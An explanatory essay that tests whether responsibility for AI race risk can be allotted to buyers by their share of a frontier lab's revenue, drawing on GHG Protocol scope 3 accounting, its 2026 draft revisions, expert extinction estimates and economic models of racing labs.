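# Allocating responsibility for AI race risk in proportion to each buyer's spending

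## What it means to divide responsibility by spending

A few companies, known as frontier laboratories, or labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and earn much of their income by selling access to them. A buyer is any organisation or person that pays for that access, directly or through a reseller such as a cloud company.

Many people think that AI labs are racing, with each one releasing models sooner and testing them less than it would if no rival were close behind. An article in Lawfare lists a "perverse race dynamic" as one of three reasons why frontier firms underinvest in safety. Race risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe that competition between labs adds to what a single unhurried developer would create. Writers disagree about how bad an event has to be to count as a catastrophe. Some mean human extinction, while a model liability bill drafted by the advocacy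 group Future of Life Institute (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

A company that pays a lab might therefore ask: if this lab helps to cause a catastrophe, what part of that is ours? One way to answer is to copy carbon accounting, where companies often estimate their suppliers' emissions from the money they spent, and to divide the risk by spending:

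> buyer's allotment = race risk × lab's part of that risk × (buyer's payments ÷ lab's revenue)

The fraction in brackets is the buyer's spending share, with payments and revenue measured over the same period. Spending is the allocation key here, which is the quantity used to divide a total among contributors. Accountants also use other keys, such as mass or ownership.

In a hypothetical market, Lab A has yearly revenue of $50 billion, Lab B $30 billion and Lab C $20 billion. An insurer pays Lab A $10 million a year, which is 0.02% of Lab A's revenue and 0.01% of the three labs' total revenue. We assume that race risk is one percentage point, meaning that competition raises the probability of catastrophe from, for example, 4% to 5%. We also assume for now that each lab's share of this risk matches its share of total revenue, so Lab A's share is half. The insurer's share of the risk is then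 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.0002, or a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

How much a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe matters depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. The chance would amount to 8,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive, but only 0.0001 if it killed 100 people, the Future of Life Institute's threshold.

### Why anyone would want to do it this way

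The calculation takes little work. The insurer already has its invoices, and the only financial figure it needs for Lab A is its revenue. The two risk terms are much harder to estimate, but they are the same for every customer of the lab, so they could all use the same estimates.

Companies also know the procedure from carbon accounting. In the spend-based method of GHG Protocol's *Technical Guidance for Calculating Scope 3 Emissions* (2022), a company multiplies the value of what it bought by an emission factor in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per dollar. (Scope 3 covers emissions in a company's value chain from sources that other companies own or control, except those from purchased energy.) In the example, the emission factor is replaced by an average risk per dollar. Lab A's half a percentage point of risk, divided by $50 billion, is one in ten trillion per dollar, and multiplying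 that by $10 million again gives the insurer's one in a million. Some buyers already use the spend-based method to estimate emissions from the electricity behind their AI. The consultancy Stanton Chase describes multiplying spending by an industry emissions factor as the standard fallback when a supplier publishes no figures.

The same rule applies to every buyer. A person who pays Lab A $20 a month gets an allotment of about one in 42 billion, which is about 40,000 times smaller than the insurer's because the person pays about 40,000 times less. The rule has no minimum spend, so nobody can say they paid too little to count, and no large customer carries more than its proportion. This is an advantage over arguing case by case about which buyers are big enough to matter.

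### Cause, blame and what is owed

The word "responsibility" in the insurer's question could mean the insurer's causal contribution (how much its payments added to the risk), its blame (how far others can fairly hold those payments against it) or its obligations (what it should now pay, do or stop doing). People easily shift between these meanings, and using a single percentage makes that even easier.

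A buyer's contribution to the risk can differ from the blame it deserves. Suppose that Lab A would have replaced the insurer's $10 million with money from investors the next morning and spent it in the same way. The insurer's payments then added almost nothing to the risk, yet a critic could still blame it for paying a company that it believed to be reckless. Or suppose that the insurer signed a long contract before anyone had grounds for worry, and its money helped to pay for a dangerous model. In that case the insurer contributed to the risk but deserves little or no blame.

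Separate rules determine who owes compensation for harm. Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm even without proof that it was at fault. The Future of Life Institute's bill places liability for catastrophic harm only on frontier developers, not on deployers or end users. Under that bill, the insurer would owe nothing after a catastrophe, whatever its spending had made possible. Anyone who thinks the bill is too lenient on buyers needs a moral argument for that view, which the 0.02% figure doesn't provide.

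Environmental accounting has the same gap between what is measured and who is responsible. Vasconcellos Oliveira (2019), in *A Methodological Framework for Developing More Just Footprints*, writes that footprints "can be seen as a proxy for environmental responsibility". A proxy is useful as long as it changes with what it represents, and anyone using spending shares as a proxy for responsibility would have to show this separately for cause, blame and debt.

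Even the causal meaning splits in two. Attributional accounting divides an existing total among parties within a set boundary. Consequential accounting estimates how a total would change if someone made a particular decision. Brander (2021), in *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of*, complained that professionals, policy-makers and standard-setters too often fail to distinguish them. (The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which published his article, now prefers "allocational" to "attributional".)

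Electricity illustrates the difference. Everyone on a grid draws from one pool, and nobody can trace a unit of power back to a particular plant. Gillenwater (2025) explains in *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting* that an inventory therefore assigns each consumer emissions at the pool's average rate, whereas estimating a decision's effect requires marginal emissions, those of the plants that would raise or lower their output in response. The insurer's allotment uses an average of one chance in ten trillion per dollar. The marginal risk, which is the extra risk from one more dollar, could be higher, lower or zero, and cannot be found by dividing total risk by total spending.

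### Five tests of coherence

People who calculate environmental footprints have already met most of the non-AI reasons a number can fail as a measure of shares. Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, looked for a way to split environmental pressure between producers and consumers into portions that are "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive". They considered a list of properties that Rodrigues and co-workers had proposed the year before. According to that list, a good indicator counts indirect effects, follows economic causality, sums across agents to the world total, rises when an agent's direct pressure rises, and treats production and consumption symmetrically. Lenzen and colleagues accepted every property except symmetry, which they rejected because firms at different points in a supply chain have very unequal choices. The tests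 below use some of these properties and add what a buyer needs.

The parts should add up to the whole, and under the spending formula they do, at least on paper. The spending shares of Lab A's customers sum to 100% of its revenue, so their allotments sum to Lab A's part of the risk. If the labs' parts sum to one, all the allotments together equal race risk. But this assigns all the responsibility to customers and none to the lab that built the models or the investors who financed it. *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Gallego and Lenzen, 2005) avoids a similar result by dividing responsibility among consumers, producers, workers and investors. The spending formula would need an extra term to do the same.

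Without that term it is easy to count the same risk twice. If an investor who owns a tenth of Lab A reasons by ownership and accepts a tenth of the lab's part, while the customers reason by spending and accept all of it, the claims add up to 110%. According to Lenzen and colleagues, this happened with ecological footprints once businesses began to calculate their own alongside those of cities and nations, and the sum exceeded the national total. Carbon accountants tolerate such overlap between companies, and GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* only warns against adding Scope 3 figures across companies to get a region's total. The overlap is acceptable to a company that only wants to track its own emissions from year to year. The insurer can accept it less easily, because it asked for its share of a total.

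Relabelling a transaction should not change any firm's share of responsibility. This test catches measures that pass the previous two, as Lenzen and colleagues showed with an earlier scheme for sharing emissions along a supply chain. Suppose three firms in a chain emit 50, 30 and 20 units. The scheme takes the running totals (50, 80 and 100) and scales them down to sum to the true total of 100, which gives the firms about 22, 35 and 43. If another firm then adds an agent at the end of the chain who contributes neither value nor emissions, the running totals become 50, 80, 100 and 100, and the scaled shares become about 15, 24, 30 and 30. The shares still sum to 100, with no double counting, but the first firm's share has fallen by nearly a third because of the added agent.

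The insurer could do much the same by buying the same access through a reseller that passes on the full $10 million. Lab A's ledger would then list the reseller as the customer, and the insurer's allotment would drop to zero if "payments to the lab" is read literally. Defining a buyer as anyone who pays directly or through a reseller fixes this, as long as the reseller doesn't also report the $10 million as its own.

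Equal contributions should get equal shares of responsibility, but this test depends on how contributions are measured. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* announced a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for federal agencies at $1 per agency. Under the spending formula, a private subscriber who paid $20 a month over that year carries 240 times the share of an entire agency. Someone who thinks buyers contribute only money will accept that result, but someone who thinks a lab also gains from the number of people who use its models, or from having the government as a customer, will say the formula misses most of what the agency contributed. The test can't settle this disagreement by itself, but anyone who applies it has to say what counts as a contribution.

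Finally, the number should help a buyer decide something, which is probably the hardest test for the formula. If the insurer moves its $10 million from Lab A to Lab B, its spending share rises to about 0.033%, because Lab B is smaller. But Lab B's part of the risk is also smaller, 30% instead of 50%. The two effects cancel exactly, so the insurer's allotment stays at one in a million, and it would do so even if Lab B were far more careful than Lab A. As long as revenue determines each lab's part of the risk, a buyer can't use the formula to choose between labs, though its allotment does fall if it spends less.

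Changes in a buyer's share over time are also hard to interpret. If Lab A's revenue doubles and the insurer's bill stays the same, the insurer's share halves to 0.01% even though the insurer has done nothing. Gillenwater warns that a trend in an emissions inventory mixes the effects of every factor, and that a company that uses its inventory to guide decisions can raise global emissions while its own figure falls.

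### Whether anyone has adopted it

The formula is an analogy that draws partly on carbon accounting and partly on informal writing by people who felt uneasy about their own subscriptions. In *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?*, forum user nem compared paying to being "a raindrop in a dangerous flood". Jeffrey Ladish, in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* (2023), used donations to offset his expected fees. A contributor to the 2024 thread *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?* cancelled a ChatGPT subscription, partly because OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. These writers were deciding whether to pay or what to donate in return, which did not require calculating their share of the total risk.

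Law and policy proposals that divide responsibility mostly divide it among the labs. Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* takes from climate legislation the idea that the biggest contributors to a shared problem owe more towards dealing with it. The Lawfare article would make frontier companies, but not their customers, jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what any one company could pay.

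No standard-setter appears to have adopted a rule that divides responsibility for AI risk by spending. The nearest official text is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. The OECD released it at the India AI Impact Summit, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and covers buyers. It sorts enterprises into suppliers of inputs (including providers of capital), companies that build, deploy or operate AI systems, and companies that use them. The insurer is a user, and the OECD expects users to look for harms they might cause, contribute to or be directly linked to through a business relationship.

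Under the OECD's introductory chapter, how much a company should do depends on its size, its involvement with the harm and the harm's severity. The chapter has no formula for dividing responsibility and no total to divide. A user whose AI system carries no significant risk may put other problems first. So a clinic that spends little on a model but relies on it for diagnosis could have more to do than an insurer that spends $10 million on a model to draft letters.

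## How carbon accounting assigns emissions to buyers

The spending formula borrows from the rules of GHG Protocol, which began in 1998 and is a partnership of businesses, governments and non-governmental organisations. Its current rules for supply chains are in the *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2011), which sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 emissions come from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys. Scope 3 emissions are all the others in its value chain, upstream (from what it buys) and downstream (from what it sells).

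For the insurer in the earlier example, gas burned in its own boilers is scope 1, power for its offices is scope 2, and whatever Lab A emits to run models for it is scope 3. GHG Protocol describes a company as having control over its direct emissions and influence over its indirect ones, and the standard's main purpose is to help companies find where they can cut the most. A scope 3 figure is therefore meant as a guide to where the buyer might be able to reduce emissions, not as a judgment of the buyer.

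Payments for an AI model belong to the first of Scope 3's 15 categories, purchased goods and services. This category counts emissions "cradle to gate", from the extraction of raw materials until the buyer receives the product.

### Four ways to count a purchase

Companies can calculate category 1 emissions in four ways, which GHG Protocol illustrates with invented purchases.

In the supplier-specific method, the buyer multiplies the quantity it bought by the supplier's calculated footprint per unit of that product. For example, if a construction company buys 200,000 kg of cement and the supplier reports 0.15 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilogram, the company counts 30,000 kg of emissions.

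The hybrid method combines a supplier's own figures with averages from other sources. Suppose a printing company buys 12,000 T-shirts from a supplier that knows only what its own factory emitted for the order, which was 3,000 kg from electricity and gas and 50 kg from waste. For cotton farming and the other steps before the factory, the company uses a database figure of 5.6 kg per shirt. The order's emissions total 70,250 kg.

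With the average-data method, the printing company would ignore the factory's figures and use the database's figure for the whole shirt. At 6 kg per shirt, the same order comes to 72,000 kg.

The spend-based method, which the insurer's calculation copies, doesn't even require the number of shirts:

> emissions = sum over purchases of (value in dollars × emission factor in kg per dollar)

If a manufacturer spends $6,000 on aluminium and the emission factor is 0.5 kg per dollar, the manufacturer counts 3,000 kg of emissions. If the factor comes from an earlier year, the buyer first corrects for inflation.

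GHG Protocol ranks the methods in that order, from most to least specific to the supplier, and recommends the spend-based method when the others aren't feasible. It also suggests screening purchases with the less specific methods first, to find out which ones are worth studying more closely. A company that spends $20 million on coffee beans and $1 million on sugar might ask its main bean suppliers for emissions data and use an average for the sugar.

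A more specific figure isn't always more accurate. If a supplier keeps poor records, or has to split its emissions among many products by a doubtful rule, an industry average can be closer to the truth. Similarly, if a lab gave customers its own estimate of the risk it creates, the estimate wouldn't be more reliable just because it was specific to that lab.

### Where a factor per dollar comes from

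Most of the calculation in the spend-based method goes into deriving the emission factor. This factor usually comes from an input-output table, which records how much each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar of its own output. Analysts add each industry's direct emissions to the table and then trace purchases back through the economy.

A made-up economy with two industries is enough to show the procedure. Software companies emit 0.05 kg per dollar of sales and spend 10 cents of each dollar on electricity. Power companies emit 4 kg per dollar of sales and spend 2 cents of each dollar on software. If *s* and *e* are the total emissions behind a dollar of software and a dollar of electricity, then:

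> s = 0.05 + 0.10e
>
> e = 4 + 0.02s

The solution is about 0.45 kg per dollar for software and 4.01 kg per dollar for electricity. Someone who spends a dollar on software is therefore assigned 0.45 kg, of which 0.40 kg comes through the electricity that software companies buy. With hundreds of industries, analysts solve the same equations in matrix form, *m = f(I − A)⁻¹*, where *f* lists direct emissions per dollar, *A* lists the purchases between industries, *I* is the identity matrix and *m* lists total emissions per dollar.

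In an example from GHG Protocol, a model of this kind assigns paper mills 1,520 tonnes of emissions per $1 million of revenue, or 1.52 kg per dollar. Its main advantage is that the table covers the whole economy, so suppliers are counted even if they don't answer a questionnaire.

The disadvantage is that reported emissions rise and fall with price. Within one industry, a $2,000 laptop is assigned four times the emissions of a $500 laptop, whatever went into making them. A buyer that negotiates a 10% discount cuts its reported emissions by 10%, while a buyer that moves to a cleaner supplier at the same price reports no change, like the insurer when it moved to Lab B.

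### One supplier, three answers

The choice of method can greatly change the emissions assigned to a buyer. Suppose a supplier has revenue of $500 million and is responsible for 1 million tonnes of emissions, including those of its own suppliers. A buyer spends $5 million with the supplier, all at the cleaner of its two divisions, which accounts for 100,000 tonnes and $400 million of revenue. The industry average is 1.5 kg of emissions per dollar.

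| What the buyer multiplies its $5 million by | Rate per dollar | Emissions assigned |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's average | 2 kg | 10,000 tonnes |
| The industry's average | 1.5 kg | 7,500 tonnes |
| The cleaner division's average | 0.25 kg | 1,250 tonnes |

All three calculations multiply spending by a rate, but only the one that uses the industry average is the spend-based method. The other two use what the GHG Protocol calls economic allocation, in which the rate is a particular supplier's emissions divided by the market value of what that supplier sells.

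The insurer's one-in-a-million allotment could come from either the spend-based method or economic allocation. Lab A's risk per dollar equals the whole market's only because the formula assumes that risk follows revenue. Once someone estimates each lab's risk separately, the two rates differ and the spending formula becomes economic allocation. The rules for allocation then matter more than those for the spend-based method.

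### The 100% rule

Allocation, in the definition that Deloitte's *6.5 Allocating Emissions* quotes from the 2011 standard, means partitioning the emissions of a single facility or other system among its outputs. GHG Protocol gives this equation for it:

> buyer's emissions = facility's total emissions × (buyer's purchases from the facility ÷ facility's total production)

Purchases and production can be measured in kilograms, items, dollars or anything else, as long as both use the same unit. Replacing emissions with risk and the facility with a lab gives the spending formula.

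According to the GHG Protocol, the allocated parts "should equal 100 percent of emissions from the system", and companies should use one consistent allocation factor throughout each system. Without a consistent factor, some emissions can go unreported because the supplier's customers can each pick a convenient rate. Customers of the cleaner division use that division's rate of 0.25 kg per dollar and together report 100,000 tonnes. The dirtier division emits 9 kg per dollar, so its customers use the supplier's average of 2 kg instead and report 200,000 tonnes on $100 million of purchases. Every customer has used a correct average, but 700,000 of the supplier's million tonnes are unreported.

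The rule covers only how to divide one system's emissions, so different companies' scope 3 figures still overlap. It is also a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement ("shall"), so a company can depart from it and still follow the standard.

Shares of emissions can add up to 100% and still be arbitrary. The GHG Protocol therefore tells companies to avoid allocation where they can measure a product's emissions directly, and otherwise to choose the key that best reflects how making the product causes the emissions. For this reason, the jeans company Levi Strauss used several keys, dividing the emissions of fabric mills by mass, those of sewing factories by number of garments, and those of shops by floor space.

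Money comes last in this order, and GHG Protocol warns that allocating by it can mislead when prices change often, when customers pay different prices for the same product, or when a price reflects high research and development costs. All three conditions apply to frontier labs. OpenAI's offer to federal agencies at $1 each is a clear example of different prices.

There is still an argument for dividing a lab's risk by spending. The GHG Protocol recommends economic allocation when companies cannot establish a physical relationship, and also when one product exists only because of demand for another. Its example is by-catch, the other fish caught along with lobsters. Dividing by weight could assign much of the boat's fuel emissions to fish nobody set out to catch, whereas dividing by value assigns most of them to the lobsters. An obvious physical measure for a lab, such as the amount of text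 its models process for each customer, seems to have little to do with how fast the lab races. If labs race because customers pay, revenue is the better measure, though this depends on how a dollar of revenue affects the race.

### The 2026 draft revisions

GHG Protocol is rewriting the standard, and two of its proposals concern calculations like the insurer's. Its *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (March 2026) sets out draft text from a 65-member technical working group. The Independent Standards Board has not approved the text, and all of it may change.

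Revision A1 would require companies to split their scope 3 emissions by the type of data used to calculate them. Companies must currently describe their methods and report the percentage of emissions calculated from suppliers' data, but they can combine spend-based estimates and measured figures into one total for each category. Under A1, readers would see how much of the total was spend-based. The revision had 80% support in the working group. The group argued that readers need to know how reliable each part of an inventory is, especially when a company claims to have cut its emissions, and that the change would give companies a reason to collect better data.

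The exact categories are not settled. One possibility is to include an "unclassified" category for companies that can't or won't sort their figures, which would make the rule easy to follow but would also let companies avoid it. GHG Protocol adds that the type of data alone doesn't show whether a figure is accurate.

Revision A8 goes further. It would bar a company from assigning itself a share of a supplier's total emissions unless the supplier is "homogeneous". The group backed this with 91% support, reasoning that when emissions per dollar vary widely between a supplier's divisions, as in the table above, the supplier's average describes none of them. In that example, A8 would rule out the 10,000-tonne figure, and the buyer would need figures for the division it uses. If the supplier refused to provide them, the buyer would probably use the industry average and report 7,500 tonnes, which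 is still six times the 1,250 tonnes implied by the division's figures. The ban therefore only helps if suppliers release more detail.

A8 has an exception for emissions that belong to no particular product. GHG Protocol lists overhead, lighting, corporate services and research and development (R&D), and says companies may allocate these to whatever the supplier sells. The working group reasoned that product footprints usually leave such emissions out, and that even a diversified supplier can assign them only by some general rule.

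Another draft rule, B1, would require companies to report at least 95% of the scope 3 emissions that the standard covers as mandatory, and 87% supported it. Companies could leave out the remaining 5%, which for many buyers would presumably be enough to cover the emissions from an AI model subscription. The spending formula has no such allowance. Adding one would save small buyers some trouble but leave their shares of the risk unassigned.

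None of this will take effect soon. GHG Protocol (2026) announced on 29 July that it and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would merge their corporate carbon standards into one. They plan to consult the public in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the merged standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. The working group drafted A1 and A8 before ISO's experts joined it, which is another reason to treat their wording as provisional.

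### Is a lab homogeneous?

Under a rule like A8 for race risk, the insurer could use Lab A's average risk per dollar only if Lab A were homogeneous. GHG Protocol has not yet defined "homogeneous", but it quotes the 2011 standard's description of a homogeneous supplier as one with "relatively uniform emissions throughout its operations".

Suppose that Lab A earns $40 billion from cheap older models and $10 billion from its newest ones, while also training models that it has not yet released. Lab A might just qualify as a homogeneous supplier for carbon, because its models run on similar servers and, if it charges more for models that need more computing, emissions per dollar could be fairly even across its products. It almost certainly wouldn't qualify for risk. An older model that many rivals can match adds little danger, however much Lab A earns from it, while the newest model may give an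 attacker abilities that nobody had before. A supplier can be homogeneous for one kind of harm and diversified for another, so anyone who borrows A8 to allocate risk has to apply the test to risk.

A buyer of older models may carry almost none of Lab A's risk, depending on where the risk arises. Some of the risk may come from the products, for example if Lab A releases a model after too little testing and a customer misuses it. The rest may come from R&D, for example if Lab A hurries to train a more capable model and loses control of it before any customer has used it. Nobody buys that model, so its risk belongs to no product, and under A8's exception it could be spread over everything Lab A sells, including the older models.

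We can see how much this matters by comparing the insurer, which spends its $10 million on older models, with a bank that spends $10 million on the newest ones. Lab A's part of race risk is still half a percentage point. We assume that older models add no risk themselves, that buyers of the newest models share the product risk in proportion to their spending, and that all customers share the R&D risk in the same way.

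| Where Lab A's risk arises | Insurer (older models) | Bank (newest models) |
|---|---|---|
| All in R&D | 1.0 in a million | 1.0 in a million |
| 80% in R&D, 20% in the newest models | 0.8 in a million | 1.8 in a million |
| 20% in R&D, 80% in the newest models | 0.2 in a million | 4.2 in a million |
| All in the newest models | 0 | 5.0 in a million |

In every row, the allotments of all Lab A's customers add up to half a percentage point, so the 100% rule gives no basis for choosing between the rows. If all the risk is in R&D, each customer's allotment is simply its share of spending, which A8 seemed to forbid. The exception restores the average that the main rule removed, to the extent that the danger lies in what the lab is building rather than in what it sells.

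The argument that most race risk lies in R&D is fairly strong. Labs compete to have the best model next year, and a customer's money can help pay for that work whichever model the customer chose. But the pressure to release early also affects products, and a lab that skips tests on a model it is about to sell creates risk that its buyers could have avoided by choosing another model. A reasonable division of responsibility probably needs to count both R&D and products.

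It's also doubtful that training a model is overhead. Research is a small activity separate from production at a jeans company, but training is how a lab makes its product. If training the newest model counts as production, the risk from training it should be assigned to the bank and the other customers who buy that model, and only the risk from work on future models should be spread over everyone. The draft lists R&D but doesn't define where it ends, which hardly matters for jeans but could change the insurer's figure severalfold.

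Future models also raise a timing problem, because this year's customers would carry the risk of training a model that only next year's customers will use. Carbon accountants face a similar problem with long-lasting machinery. Under the GHG Protocol, companies count all the emissions from making it in the year they acquire it, rather than spreading them over its life. If labs' customers did the same, each year's customers would carry the whole risk of that year's R&D. This is simple, leaves nothing out, and fits the idea that this year's revenue pays for this year's research. But a lab's risk per dollar could jump in a year of heavy training, and the insurer's allotment would jump with it even if its purchases hadn't changed.

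For the parts to add up, the draft wording of A8 would also need to change so that companies *must*, rather than *may*, allocate R&D to products. As drafted, they can leave it out. If 80% of Lab A's risk came from R&D and every customer left it out, the insurer would report zero, the bank would report one in a million, and that 80% would not appear in anyone's figures.

To fill in the table, the insurer would still need Lab A's revenue for each model and an estimate of how much risk comes from each activity, which probably only Lab A could provide. GHG Protocol allows suppliers to do the allocation themselves and pass on the result, which protects confidential business information. A lab that did this would have an incentive to assign the risk wherever its largest customers would mind least. If Lab A provided nothing, a buyer following A8 would have to use the average for the whole market.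 The insurer's figure would again be one in a million, now labelled under A1 as spend-based.

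## Turning race risk into a total and dividing it among labs

A company's carbon total mostly covers emissions that have already happened. An engineer could have metered the fuel, and tonnes from different factories can be added together. Race risk, by contrast, is someone's estimate of the probability of an event that will happen once or not at all.

Converting risk into expected deaths makes it look more like tonnes. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the assumed percentage point of race risk equals 80 million expected deaths. The insurer's 0.01% share is the 8,000 calculated earlier.

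But the insurer's 8,000 deaths are an average across possible futures, and its share isn't 8,000 in any of them. Suppose, as before, that the race raises the probability of catastrophe from 4% to 5%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 95 have no catastrophe, four have one that would have happened anyway, and one has a catastrophe because labs raced. The insurer's share is zero deaths in the first 99 futures and 800,000 in the last. Insurers are used to averages because they cover thousands of separate accidents, so what they pay out each year is close to the average. The race happens only once, so its outcome can be far from the average. The 8,000 is still useful as a weight for comparing this risk with others.

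US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At that value, the insurer's 8,000 expected deaths come to $80 billion, or 8,000 times what it paid Lab A. This figure shows how much depends on a percentage point that the example assumes, and is not an amount the insurer owes.

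### What experts estimate

Most published estimates cover catastrophe from AI as a whole, whether or not labs race, and they vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median of their answers was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

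Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. A buyer who asks a chatbot for the total will therefore probably get an answer near 10%, with no indication of how much people disagree. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, so the models' agreement is weak evidence.

Some people who have worked at the labs give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was speaking for himself, not the company, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that he considers the risk from today's models low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives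 two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is the closest to a measure of race risk, but working out how much risk the race adds would also require his estimate for the case where labs do slow down.

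Estimates also rise when the event is less extreme. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. A buyer who multiplies that 10% by 8 billion people gets an expected death toll 8,000 times too high for an event that kills a million.

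Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to estimating the probability of extinction at all. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). Even Geoffrey Hinton, who calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). An emission factor might be wrong by a factor of five, but an inspector can check it by visiting the factory. Nobody can check a probability of extinction that way, so a buyer would do better to report a range than a single allotment.

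### Risk compared with what?

Race risk is the difference in AI risk between our world and one without the race. Even a perfect estimate of AI risk in our world would not be enough to calculate it, because the answer also depends heavily on what we assume about the world without the race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A lab that arrives sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that they are illustrative. With those inputs, the probability of catastrophe is 75% when all three labs race. The table subtracts the probability under each of several alternatives from that 75% and assigns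 the insurer its usual 0.01% of the difference.

| World without the (full) race | Probability of catastrophe | Race risk | Insurer's allotment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race instead of three | 53% | 22 points | 22 in a million |
| All labs keep to one pace, with at most 12 months' delay | 47% | 28 points | 28 in a million |
| Labs choose their own pace, but speed wins no prize | 12% | 63 points | 63 in a million |
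| All labs keep to one pace, with no limit on delay | 6% | 69 points | 69 in a million |

The last row matches the definition of race risk given at the start, which measures risk against a single unhurried developer. In Gan's equations, a lone lab has no rivals to beat and bears all the danger it creates, so it chooses the same pace as the common rule. At that pace, development that would have taken 18 months takes 69. Someone who thinks governments could never agree to this might prefer using the 12-month row, which would cut every buyer's allotment by more than half.

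A single developer isn't always much safer than competing ones. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology, where the hazard of disaster depends only on how far the leading firm has got. A monopolist would continue until the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeded the hazard. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the two firms advance at least as far as a monopolist would. They stop at the same point as the monopolist if a rival's progress doesn't change a firm's proportional gain from going further, so race risk is zero even though they are competing. But if each firm has little trust that its rival is rational and learns only after a delay that the rival has stopped, both continue until disaster is certain.

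Slower development might also not reduce risk. In Gan's model, training the next model is dangerous, and so is keeping a capable model in use, a danger that builds up month by month. Delay lowers total risk only because safety research accumulates in the meantime. If the labs learned nothing from that research, they would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule, and there would again be no race risk to divide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes the more common view that racing labs sacrifice some safety for speed and leave society less time to adapt.

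Survey evidence on this is indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The 8-point gap doesn't measure race risk, because the scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, not in how many labs compete, and a single developer could also progress rapidly.

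### Which year's invoices?

The insurer divides one percentage point of risk by one year of revenue without saying how long that risk takes to build up. If it takes ten years and customers accept the full percentage point every year, they will have accepted ten percentage points in total, although the risk is only one.

Splitting the risk equally over the ten years would assign the insurer 0.1 in a million for this year's invoices. Splitting it by revenue assigns much less if the market is growing. If the labs' combined revenue is $100 billion this year and rises by 50% a year, the ten-year total is about $11.3 trillion. This year's revenue is 0.9% of that total, so the insurer's $10 million is assigned about 0.009 in a million.

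Dividing the risk according to when it arises could make this year's figure even smaller. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When labs go at full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last 3 months of that 18-month period. Customers who paid years earlier would then be assigned almost no responsibility, although they may have helped pay for the research and data centres that made those last months possible.

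No accounting convention settles this, because the answer depends on what effect early revenue has. A buyer could instead ask how much risk this year's racing adds, compared with a world in which labs race in all the other years but not this one. The risk and the buyer's spending would then cover the same period. But the yearly figures may not add up to the ten-year total, because the effect of a year without racing could depend on what labs do in the years around it.

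### Why the labs' risks don't simply add

Two labs that each emit 5 tonnes emit 10 tonnes in total, but two labs that each have an independent 5% chance of causing a world-ending catastrophe create a total risk of 9.75%. Adding the two risks would count twice the 0.25% of cases in which both labs would have caused one. This overlap hardly matters when the risks are small, but it grows with them. Three independent risks of 40% add up to 120%, while the total risk is 78.4%.

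The standard fix for independent risks is to add hazards instead of probabilities. A probability *p* corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − *p*). A 5% risk has a hazard of 0.0513, so two such risks have a total hazard of 0.1026, which converts back to a probability of 9.75%. Gan adds the labs' hazards this way. Hazards also add over time, so a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11%.

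It doesn't solve the bigger problem, which is that each lab's risk depends on the other labs. A lab with no competitors has no race risk by definition. When a second lab appears, both may become more dangerous, and the increase can't be attributed to either one alone.

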